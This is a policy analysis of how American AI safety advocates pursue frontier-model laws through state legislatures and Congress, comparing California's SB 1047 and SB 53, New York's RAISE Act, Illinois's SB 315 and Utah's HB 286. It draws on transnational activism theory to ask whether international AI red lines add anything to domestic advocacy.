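# How American AI safety advocates work through domestic politics, and what international red lines add

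## When activists need foreign governments, and when they do not

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially disasters. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon, software agents could break into other people's computers, or operators could lose control of a system. American law is unusually important to the field because most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have their headquarters in the United States. Americans who want binding rules for these companies work mainly through state legislatures, Congress, the courts, elections and opinion polls. A parallel campaign asks governments to agree on AI red lines, limits that no AI system, developer or user may cross. Its best-known document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree on international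 red lines by the end of 2026.

Political scientists have studied for some thirty years why campaigners take a national grievance abroad. The standard answer is that their own government shuts them out. This explanation suits dissidents under a dictatorship, but it is a poor fit for a campaigner in Sacramento or Albany who can walk into a legislator's office. It is not obvious what foreign governments could add to her work.

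### The boomerang pattern

The standard account of when activists seek help abroad is the boomerang, which Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) and Sikkink restated in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (2005). Activists first meet a blockage at home when the police jail them, the courts refuse their cases, or officials ignore them. They then send information about the grievance to potential allies abroad, such as nonprofits, friendly governments and international organizations. If these allies take up the cause, they press the activists' government from outside, for instance by criticizing it publicly or attaching conditions to aid.

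Chile shows the steps. After Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship ended in 1990, an amnesty law still kept victims' families from seeking justice in Chilean courts for past human rights crimes. Chilean activists took their case to Spain, where the National Audience Court could hear cases of international crimes committed abroad. They found allies there among prosecutors and in the United Left party. The Spanish case led to Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Britain could extradite him to Spain because all three countries had ratified the Torture Convention. Britain eventually let him go home for health and political reasons. But while he was in detention, the Chilean Supreme Court decided that past disappearances were ongoing crimes, which the amnesty did not cover, and victims were able to reopen hundreds of cases.

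Chile was already a democracy when this happened, and activists were blocked at home on only one issue. The foreign venue open to them was another country's court, and no international organization was involved. Both points matter for the American case.

Later scholars have found the boomerang too narrow. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* argues that researchers usually assumed activists were in poor countries and their helpers in rich ones. That assumption casts Americans as helpers and overlooks when they might need help themselves. The article proposes treating a campaign as a set of linked choices about the level at which to act (city, nation, region or world), whom to target, whether to work inside institutions or protest from outside, and which partners, if any, to work with. Under this approach, going abroad is one option among several for activists in any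 country.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes the reverse case, in which international organizations that are blocked at the international level recruit local activists. These campaigns are presumed to be as legitimate as ordinary boomerang campaigns, although they represent local people less well and are less accountable to them. A red-lines campaign that stalled among diplomats could recruit American groups in the same way, so finding the wording of an international appeal in an American bill would not by itself show that Americans had needed foreign help.

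### Four combinations of open and closed institutions

Social movement scholars use the term political opportunity structure for how open or closed a set of institutions is to influence by activists. Sikkink narrows the idea to access and applies it to both domestic and international institutions. She judges access by an institution's formal and informal procedures. For example, nonprofits can obtain consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council, and some may speak at its meetings, while the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund had no such provisions when she wrote. Since institutions at each level can be open or closed, she distinguishes four kinds of activism.

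| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic institutions closed** | Little activism and small chances of success (abortion rights campaigns in Latin America) | Boomerang pattern (Chilean victims of the dictatorship) |
| **Domestic institutions open** | Defensive transnationalization: activists go abroad to protect what they have won at home (American campaigns against the World Trade Organization) | Insider-outsider coalition: activists work mostly at home and use foreign allies now and then (Argentine human rights groups after the return of democracy) |

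When Sikkink wrote, scholars had studied the insider-outsider coalition least. She expects activists in these coalitions to put domestic change first and to "keep international activism as a complementary and compensatory option", because domestic politics is closer to home and deals more directly with the problem.

Her evidence comes from Argentina, and it shows what "complementary" can mean. Argentine lawyers had found a way around the country's amnesty laws, which did not cover the kidnapping of children whose parents the military regime had killed. The lawyers had done nearly all the legal work for a case against the former dictator Rafael Videla before foreigners were much involved. Then, in 1998, President Carlos Menem traveled to Scandinavia seeking economic contacts, and the Finnish and Swedish governments demanded inquiries into two disappearances. He was due to meet the French president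 a week later and faced a similar demand there. A few hours before that meeting, a judge loyal to Menem ordered Videla's detention. Sikkink interprets the timing as a response to Menem's trip. This is plausible, although it rests on circumstantial evidence and an interview.

The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who search for the stolen children, used international politics more deliberately. They needed a clause they could use in court, so they persuaded their foreign ministry to press for a "right to identity" in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was adopted with that clause. Argentina's constitution incorporates international law directly into domestic law, so once Argentina had ratified the convention, judges could rely on that right to order blood tests over adoptive parents' objections.

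Sikkink expects activists to keep the option of seeking foreign help if they learned to use it in an earlier boomerang phase, as the Argentines had under the dictatorship. American AI safety groups never had such a phase, so they have fewer old foreign alliances to revive, and one might expect them to seek foreign help even less than her account suggests.

### Openness changes the kind of activism

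Teri Caraway (2006), in *Political openness and transnational activism*, argues that a country's openness does not simply reduce its activists' involvement with foreigners. In the existing literature, she notes, closed institutions give activists a reason to look abroad, but repression also removes the local groups with whom foreigners could work. She compared labor activism from 1988 to 2004 in Burma (the most closed of her cases), India (the most open) and Indonesia, which moved from authoritarian rule toward democracy after President Suharto fell in May 1998. She measured openness by democracy (including the rule of law), the ability of independent groups to operate, and the freedom to move people and information across the border.

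She sorted activist tactics by what they require. Some need close cooperation with local groups. Others can go ahead without it, but only where victims have no remedy at home. Still others can go ahead without local cooperation even where victims do have a remedy at home.

| Kind of activism | Burma | Indonesia under Suharto | Indonesia after Suharto | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast campaigns with local partners | None | Against corporations, with nonprofits | Against corporations, with nonprofits and unions | On marginalized workers, with nonprofits and unions |
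| Building up local unions | None | Only with the state-backed union | With many unions | With many unions |
| Action on a few grave abuses, where victims lack a remedy at home | Lawsuit in an American court over forced labor; campaigns for jailed activists | Campaigns for jailed activists | Campaigns for jailed activists | None |
| Action on a few grave abuses, whatever the remedy at home | Petitions against European and American trade preferences | Petitions against American trade preferences | None | None |
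| Action on many abuses, where victims lack a remedy at home | Boycott of all companies doing business there | None | None | None |
| Action on many abuses, whatever the remedy at home | Complaints to the International Labor Organization by international unions | The same, by international unions | The same, by international and Indonesian unions | The same, usually by Indian unions |

The last row is the most instructive for an open country. Complaints to the International Labor Organization, the United Nations body for labor standards, occurred everywhere, but who filed them and what they were about varied with how open the country was. Foreign unions complained on behalf of the Burmese, mostly about the law itself, while Indian unions filed most of the complaints about India, largely about enforcement.

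As a country becomes more open, its activists lose some ways to seek help abroad. The Alien Tort Claims Act, an old American statute on violations of international law, let foreign victims sue corporations in American courts only if they could not get a fair hearing at home. Victims of the Bhopal gas disaster tried to sue Union Carbide under the act, but the case failed because they had already secured compensation through Indian courts.

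Caraway says that openness determines which types of activism fit a country, but not how much activism takes place or whether it succeeds. Her cases also limit how far her findings apply to the United States. All three countries were targets of outside pressure, and some of the strongest pressure came from American courts and trade law. She has no case in which the United States is the target. If her pattern holds there, American AI safety groups would bring claims to international bodies themselves and run joint campaigns with foreign partners as equals. They would have little use for the rescue operations that were needed in Burma.

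### The advocates and the government they face

Advocates today include nonprofits, social movements, public interest lawyers, the media, politicians from government and opposition, businesses and academics, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners et al., 2025). Nearly all of these are active in American AI safety. Here, an advocate is anyone who publicly works for binding duties or limits on AI developers because of severe risks. Nonprofits such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund draft and lobby for bills. Researchers testify, and current and former employees of AI companies report what they have seen inside. Some legislators are advocates too. Scott Wiener wrote California's 2025 law on frontier models as a state senator, and Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state assemblyman.

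AI companies are harder to classify as advocates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the California law, but a company can support one bill and oppose the next, and it has a commercial stake in both. A company therefore counts as an advocate only for the measures it supports.

American AI safety advocates can seek action from unusually many parts of government. Each of the fifty states has its own legislature, governor and courts, and may regulate companies that do business there unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it federal preemption. To pass a bill in Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate must approve the same text. The president may sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate,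 so a minority can usually stop them. Voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, including in November 2026, which can change the majority in either chamber. The term of President Donald Trump, a Republican, runs until January 2029.

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order without Congress, but an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Courts can strike down both state and federal laws. Each state also has an attorney general, a chief legal officer who can sue companies and is elected in most states. To make a treaty, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Even then, many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. American advocates therefore could not count on copying what the Grandmothers did in Argentina, and would probably have to go back to Congress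 after an agreement on red lines.

### Where American AI safety falls in the table

By Sikkink's test of access, American AI safety belongs with the insider-outsider coalitions. At home, advocates can lobby, sue, testify, campaign and run for office. Internationally, they can approach the United Nations, where the organizers of the Global Call announced their appeal. But they have little to win internationally, because no worldwide institution can license, inspect or fine a frontier developer.

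Open domestic institutions do not guarantee success either. Sikkink mentions the American movement against the Iraq war as a possible insider-outsider coalition. She writes that American institutions were not formally closed to it but had been "rather deaf to its demands". AI safety advocates turned away by a president or a Senate minority are in much the same position, because they have lost an argument or a vote but can try again.

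A country can also be open to activists on some issues and closed on others. Central bank independence puts monetary policy beyond the reach of ordinary politics even in democracies, and Chile's amnesty law closed the courts to one kind of claim while the rest of the system was opening. Similarly, American campaigners cannot follow classified work on military AI the way they can read and amend a state bill on safety reports. A federal statute that displaced state AI laws would resemble the Chilean amnesty in form, if in nothing else, because it would close institutions to a particular claim while leaving them open to others.

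Federalism also gives activists a partial substitute for foreign allies, because they can turn to another level of American government. Civil rights campaigners in the American South could not defeat segregationists locally, so they used tactics that would provoke the federal government to intervene. Sikkink compares this with the boomerang, although the outside pressure came from Washington rather than from foreign governments. AI safety advocates have often gone the other way, turning to the states when Congress was unresponsive.

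### Two reasons for staying at home

If American advocates seldom recruit foreign governments, they may not need to, because domestic institutions are open enough that a trip abroad would waste time. Or foreign pressure may give them no leverage. Keck and Sikkink argue that success depends partly on how vulnerable the target is, and a great power is not very vulnerable. Menem wanted investment and a friendly reception in Paris, but few governments have anything that an American president wants badly enough to change AI policy for it.

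The record on torture under President George W. Bush gives the no-leverage explanation some support. *The United States and torture* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 2013) found that American officials were intensely aware of domestic and international pressure, but compliance with the ban on torture did not improve until the Bush administration had left office. This is a hard case for foreign pressure, since it concerned national security and a government that had made up its mind. Officials worried in particular about prosecution at home, under American statutes that implemented international human rights law.

 

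An international rule reached them through domestic law, which is how an insider-outsider coalition would hope to use one.

Both explanations predict that advocates will stay at home while domestic channels are open, but their predictions differ when a channel closes. If Congress displaced state AI laws and put nothing in their place, and advocates had stayed home for lack of need, some of them should turn to foreign governments. If they had stayed home for lack of leverage, they should turn to another domestic channel, such as the courts or the next election, or give up. The test is imperfect because other American channels would still be open, and a move from legislatures to courts would fit either explanation. An issue on which most channels are shut would give a clearer result, and military AI comes closest. The no-need explanation implies more foreign work on military AI than on consumer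 products, while the no-leverage explanation does not imply this difference.

Comparing countries would also help. Advocates in a small, open democracy have at least as much access at home as Americans do, but their government is easier to press from outside. If they recruit foreign allies much more often than Americans do, leverage probably explains the difference.

The target of foreign pressure also matters, because a foreign regulator may have no leverage over the White House but strong leverage over an American company that wants to sell in its market. If the no-leverage explanation is right, Americans who do go abroad should ask for rules on companies and spend little effort seeking diplomatic pressure on Washington. If activists instead go abroad out of need, their choice of target should depend on what is blocked at home.

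Finally, advocates' strategy papers, budgets and grant applications can show why a group worked only through domestic politics. Sikkink holds that opportunities count only as activists perceive them, so a group that believes foreign pressure is useless will not try it, whether or not the belief is true. But only cases in which someone tried foreign pressure can settle whether it would have worked. In one such case, American opponents of the Iraq war sought foreign allies even though they had open institutions at home, which counts against the idea that openness alone keeps activists from going abroad. Their alliance with governments and international organizations worked to deny the war international support, but the United States invaded anyway.

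## State legislatures

State legislatures have given American AI safety advocates their clearest victories. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, while Congress passed nothing comparable. The three laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing about those risks. Legislators in California and New York had also voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but California's governor vetoed the ban and New York's governor negotiated its removal.

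### How one state binds a national company

A legislator must introduce a bill, but in California an outside group that helped write it can be its formal sponsor. The California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of the bill. The Secure AI Project's policy director, Scott Wisor, later helped shape the Illinois law.

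Companies and advocates testify at committee hearings on the bill, and legislators amend it in committee or on the floor. If it passes, the governor can sign or veto it. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year, which gives her a chance to rewrite even a bill that passed almost unanimously.

A state law affects companies based elsewhere because they want to do business in the state. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part in New York state", so a San Francisco company with customers in Brooklyn has to comply. It could stop serving New York, but it would lose one of the country's largest markets. Disclosure requirements have effects outside the state even more easily, because once a developer posts its safety plan online for California, people in every state can read it.

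Small states have less leverage. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned in December 2026 that some services might leave states where compliance was too difficult. That threat is more believable in Utah than in California. But a company would save very little by leaving a small state whose rules it already follows elsewhere, so legislators in small states have a practical reason to copy existing rules.

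### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first draft required developers to decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes this as a reasonable belief that the model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The draft also set up a state body to oversee frontier models and placed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

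Legislators dropped the safety determination but kept other strict requirements. The text they passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such a harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance.

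The bill would also have required independent auditors to check compliance every year from 2026, and developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

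OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that a threshold based on computing power and cost would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large models in harmless ones.

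This objection cannot have been decisive by itself, because a year later Newsom signed a bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of companies above the threshold.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took up its recommendations. Staff of the California Assembly (2025) described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on the first anniversary of his veto.

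The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

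A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers, though SB 1047 would have protected a broader group.

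Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had no release ban, shutdown requirement or audits. It also, less visibly, narrowed the rule on reporting stolen models. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft itself counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so officials might not hear of a stolen model until someone has been hurt.

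### New York adopts California's wording

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill was plainly based on SB 1047. It had the same threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, "safety and security protocol", 72-hour deadline and ban on releasing a model at an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It repeated, almost word for word, an instruction that courts "disregard corporate formalities" when companies arrange their affairs to avoid liability. The bill also provided for yearly audits and protected whistleblowers.

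Before the final vote, New York legislators removed the audits, the whistleblower section and the clause on corporate formalities from the *Responsible AI safety and education act*. The version they passed (New York State Senate, 2025) kept the release ban and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's formula gives for a $100 million model. The Senate approved the bill almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

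Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

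The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that largely follows California's SB 53. It dropped the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. The drafters even copied California's reason for legislating, that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks but some were not disclosing enough.

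The bill's successive texts show that legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections before passing it, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes those losses to the 2026 amendments as well. Advocates therefore lost the audits in the legislature, which kept the ban until the governor asked for changes.

Hochul's deal also strengthened the law by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer it and can make further rules, a power that California gave no agency. The deal also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay toward the office's costs before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is more like a business registration than a safety license.

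### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois legislators had several AI safety bills to choose from in early 2026. The *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), an early House bill, would have created a law with the same title as California's SB 53, including a version of that law's public computing project, CalCompute, called "ILCompute". Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined frontier AI safety with protections for children who use chatbots.

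A third bill, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have exempted developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication condition by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements. When states copy each other's bills, they therefore spread protections for industry as well as safety duties, and advocates have to watch for both.

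The bill that became law was SB 315, sponsored by Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The Senate passed it on 21 May after four floor amendments, and the General Assembly completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the House vote was unanimous and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted no. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

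Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definitions and thresholds, and New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The wording of this "new" audit requirement is older than the law. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The RAISE Act contained the same words when Gounardes introduced it, and SB 1047 had a very similar clause. The provision failed in California and New York but became law in Illinois two years after it first passed a legislature. Working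 in many states helps advocates because, after a defeat in one, they can reuse a tested draft in another.

The Illinois drafters also tightened the audit requirement. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other beyond the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A developer can comply with a designated federal standard instead only if that standard requires comparable audits.

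TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Wisor made nearly the opposite criticism. Because auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, a company could write a weak one, follow it perfectly and still release something dangerous. Both objections have merit. Clearer standards would resolve much of TechNet's objection, but resolving Wisor's would require giving auditors the authority to judge the risk itself.

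California legislators have tried to settle who should check AI systems. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defense in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state. As introduced, neither bill would have banned an AI capability.

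### Utah and the "unfixable" bill

California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Utah was a test of whether a Republican state would pass a similar law. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286 in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its terms, which resembled California's. The bill set a threshold of 10^26 training operations and placed the heaviest duties on companies that earned at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a public safety plan and report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have been able to sue.

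In line with his earlier work on social media, Fiefia's bill would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Didech's early Illinois bill had paired the same two subjects.

HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February, the White House office that handles relations with the states sent a letter to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of Utah's Senate. It was "categorically opposed" to the bill, it wrote, and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reported that Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it. Both accounts can be true if he withdrew it because he saw that the Senate would not pass it.

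The reasons to blame the letter for the bill's failure are its timing and its recipient, a majority leader, who has a large say in what reaches the floor. These aren't proof, since bills also die for lack of time or votes. But the word "unfixable" suggests that the White House was not bargaining over details. Fiefia could have offered amendments to an ordinary opponent, but he had little to offer an administration that objected to the state acting at all.

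The White House had no formal power over a Utah bill, but it had influence within the party that controlled the legislature, and a December 2025 executive order had already barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds. In Illinois, Republicans supported SB 315 by large margins even though the White House had asked Congress in March to override state AI laws. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law without criticism as similar to California's and New York's. Unlike Utah Republicans, Illinois Republicans could not have stopped the bill, so they risked less by opposing the White House. Their votes therefore don't show that Republican majorities elsewhere will pass the same law.

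After HB 286 was defeated, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary on 23 June by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on this issue and still win easily, though voters may have backed him for other reasons. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill, and Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits.

He also helps to spread such bills. He and Representative Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers. In June he joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws. When the White House blocked him, he turned to voters, colleagues in other states and the next legislative session. One would expect this of an advocate in an open political system, but we can't tell from his case whether he didn't need foreign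 allies or saw no leverage in them.

### What the laws forbid

The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not ban any AI capability. A company may train a model that can help make a pathogen or copy itself without authorization, and these laws do not require the company to keep that model off the market. The table shows what changed as the bills moved through the states.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
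|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release at unreasonable risk** | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Independent audits** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
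| **Outcome** | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 2026 | Signed December 2025, then replaced | In force January 2027 | In force January 2027 |

Even the two lost bans differed from AI red lines, because they barred release when the risk was "unreasonable" rather than listing forbidden capabilities. This left the developer to judge the risk first and a court to review that judgment, perhaps after the harm. Wiener's original safety determination came closer to a red line because it depended on whether a model had a hazardous capability.

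State legislatures passed both bans, but governors blocked them. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that advocates find it harder to get a ban signed than passed.

The laws that remain contain one indirect prohibition. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework rules out releasing a model that crosses some danger threshold, doing so is a violation. However, the company sets the threshold, and SB 53 lets it change the threshold if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so its voluntary commitment is legally binding only until the company revises it.

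Enforcement against large developers is weak. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as one. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general seek an injunction against a violation, but the general enforcement clauses of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide only for civil penalties. A developer that broke its safety framework to release a valuable model might consider the penalty minor, although bad publicity and ordinary lawsuits could cost it far more.

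It is too early to know whether disclosure will change what companies do. California's first public summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. These summaries may give legislators the evidence they need for stricter rules, but they may also show very little because so few kinds of incident qualify for reporting.

### The objection of fifty rulebooks

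Technology companies argue that they cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. States may define AI products differently or make conflicting demands. Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Compliance costs fall hardest on small businesses, which have fewer lawyers.

CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA made the same argument when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad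 AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

The bill count is a poor guide to frontier regulation. It covers every kind of AI law, including laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. When CCIA published the count in November 2025, California was the only state with a law specifically on frontier safety. The argument about small businesses also mostly doesn't apply to frontier regulation, because the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

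State laws on frontier models have converged. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois treated it as one. All three laws use the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires the auditor Illinois requires will meet most of the other two states' requirements.

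OpenAI has accepted part of this reply. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that aligned laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have restricted what it could release. Its support for the later bills is good evidence that companies can tolerate several similar state laws, but weak evidence that they would accept strict ones.

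Convergence has also had a downside for advocates. The RAISE Act lost its release ban when Hochul brought it into line with California's law, and anyone who wants to trim the next bill can use the same demand for uniformity. Illinois shows that legislators can add to the common text, but each addition makes the industry's complaint about differing state laws a little more accurate. New York's power to write further rules could also widen the differences between states.

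At the December panel, Fiefia argued that states should keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

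## Congress and the fight over overriding state laws

The three-year freeze that Fiefia criticized comes from a House discussion draft of June 2026. The bill that grew out of the draft, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state laws on frontier safety with no end date. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026. In Congress, AI safety advocates have helped stop proposals that would have overridden state laws, but they have not yet won a federal law on frontier models.

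### How advocates work on Congress

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so advocates usually begin with members' staff. They brief aides, suggest wording and propose witnesses for hearings. Once a member agrees to sponsor a bill, advocates look for co-sponsors, preferably from both parties, to show leaders that it has support. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

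The bill then goes to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether to hold a hearing and a vote. If it clears committee, the majority's leaders decide whether the whole chamber votes on it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. After its drafters split it up, eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," said Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the draft. Obernolte belonged to the majority and chaired its policy committee, so advocates with fewer allies in the House can expect to wait longer.

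Advocates also try to reach members through voters. In early June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan, a Democrat and the draft's other author, published it that week with the freeze included. In November she proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The advertisements may have contributed to this change, but by then she had also heard from unions, state lawmakers and fellow Democrats.

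Advocates and companies try to attach proposals to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization bill. Few members will vote against a defense bill because of one unrelated clause, so a proposal that would fail on its own can still become law. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to use the fiscal 2027 defense bill to tighten limits on AI chip sales to China, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

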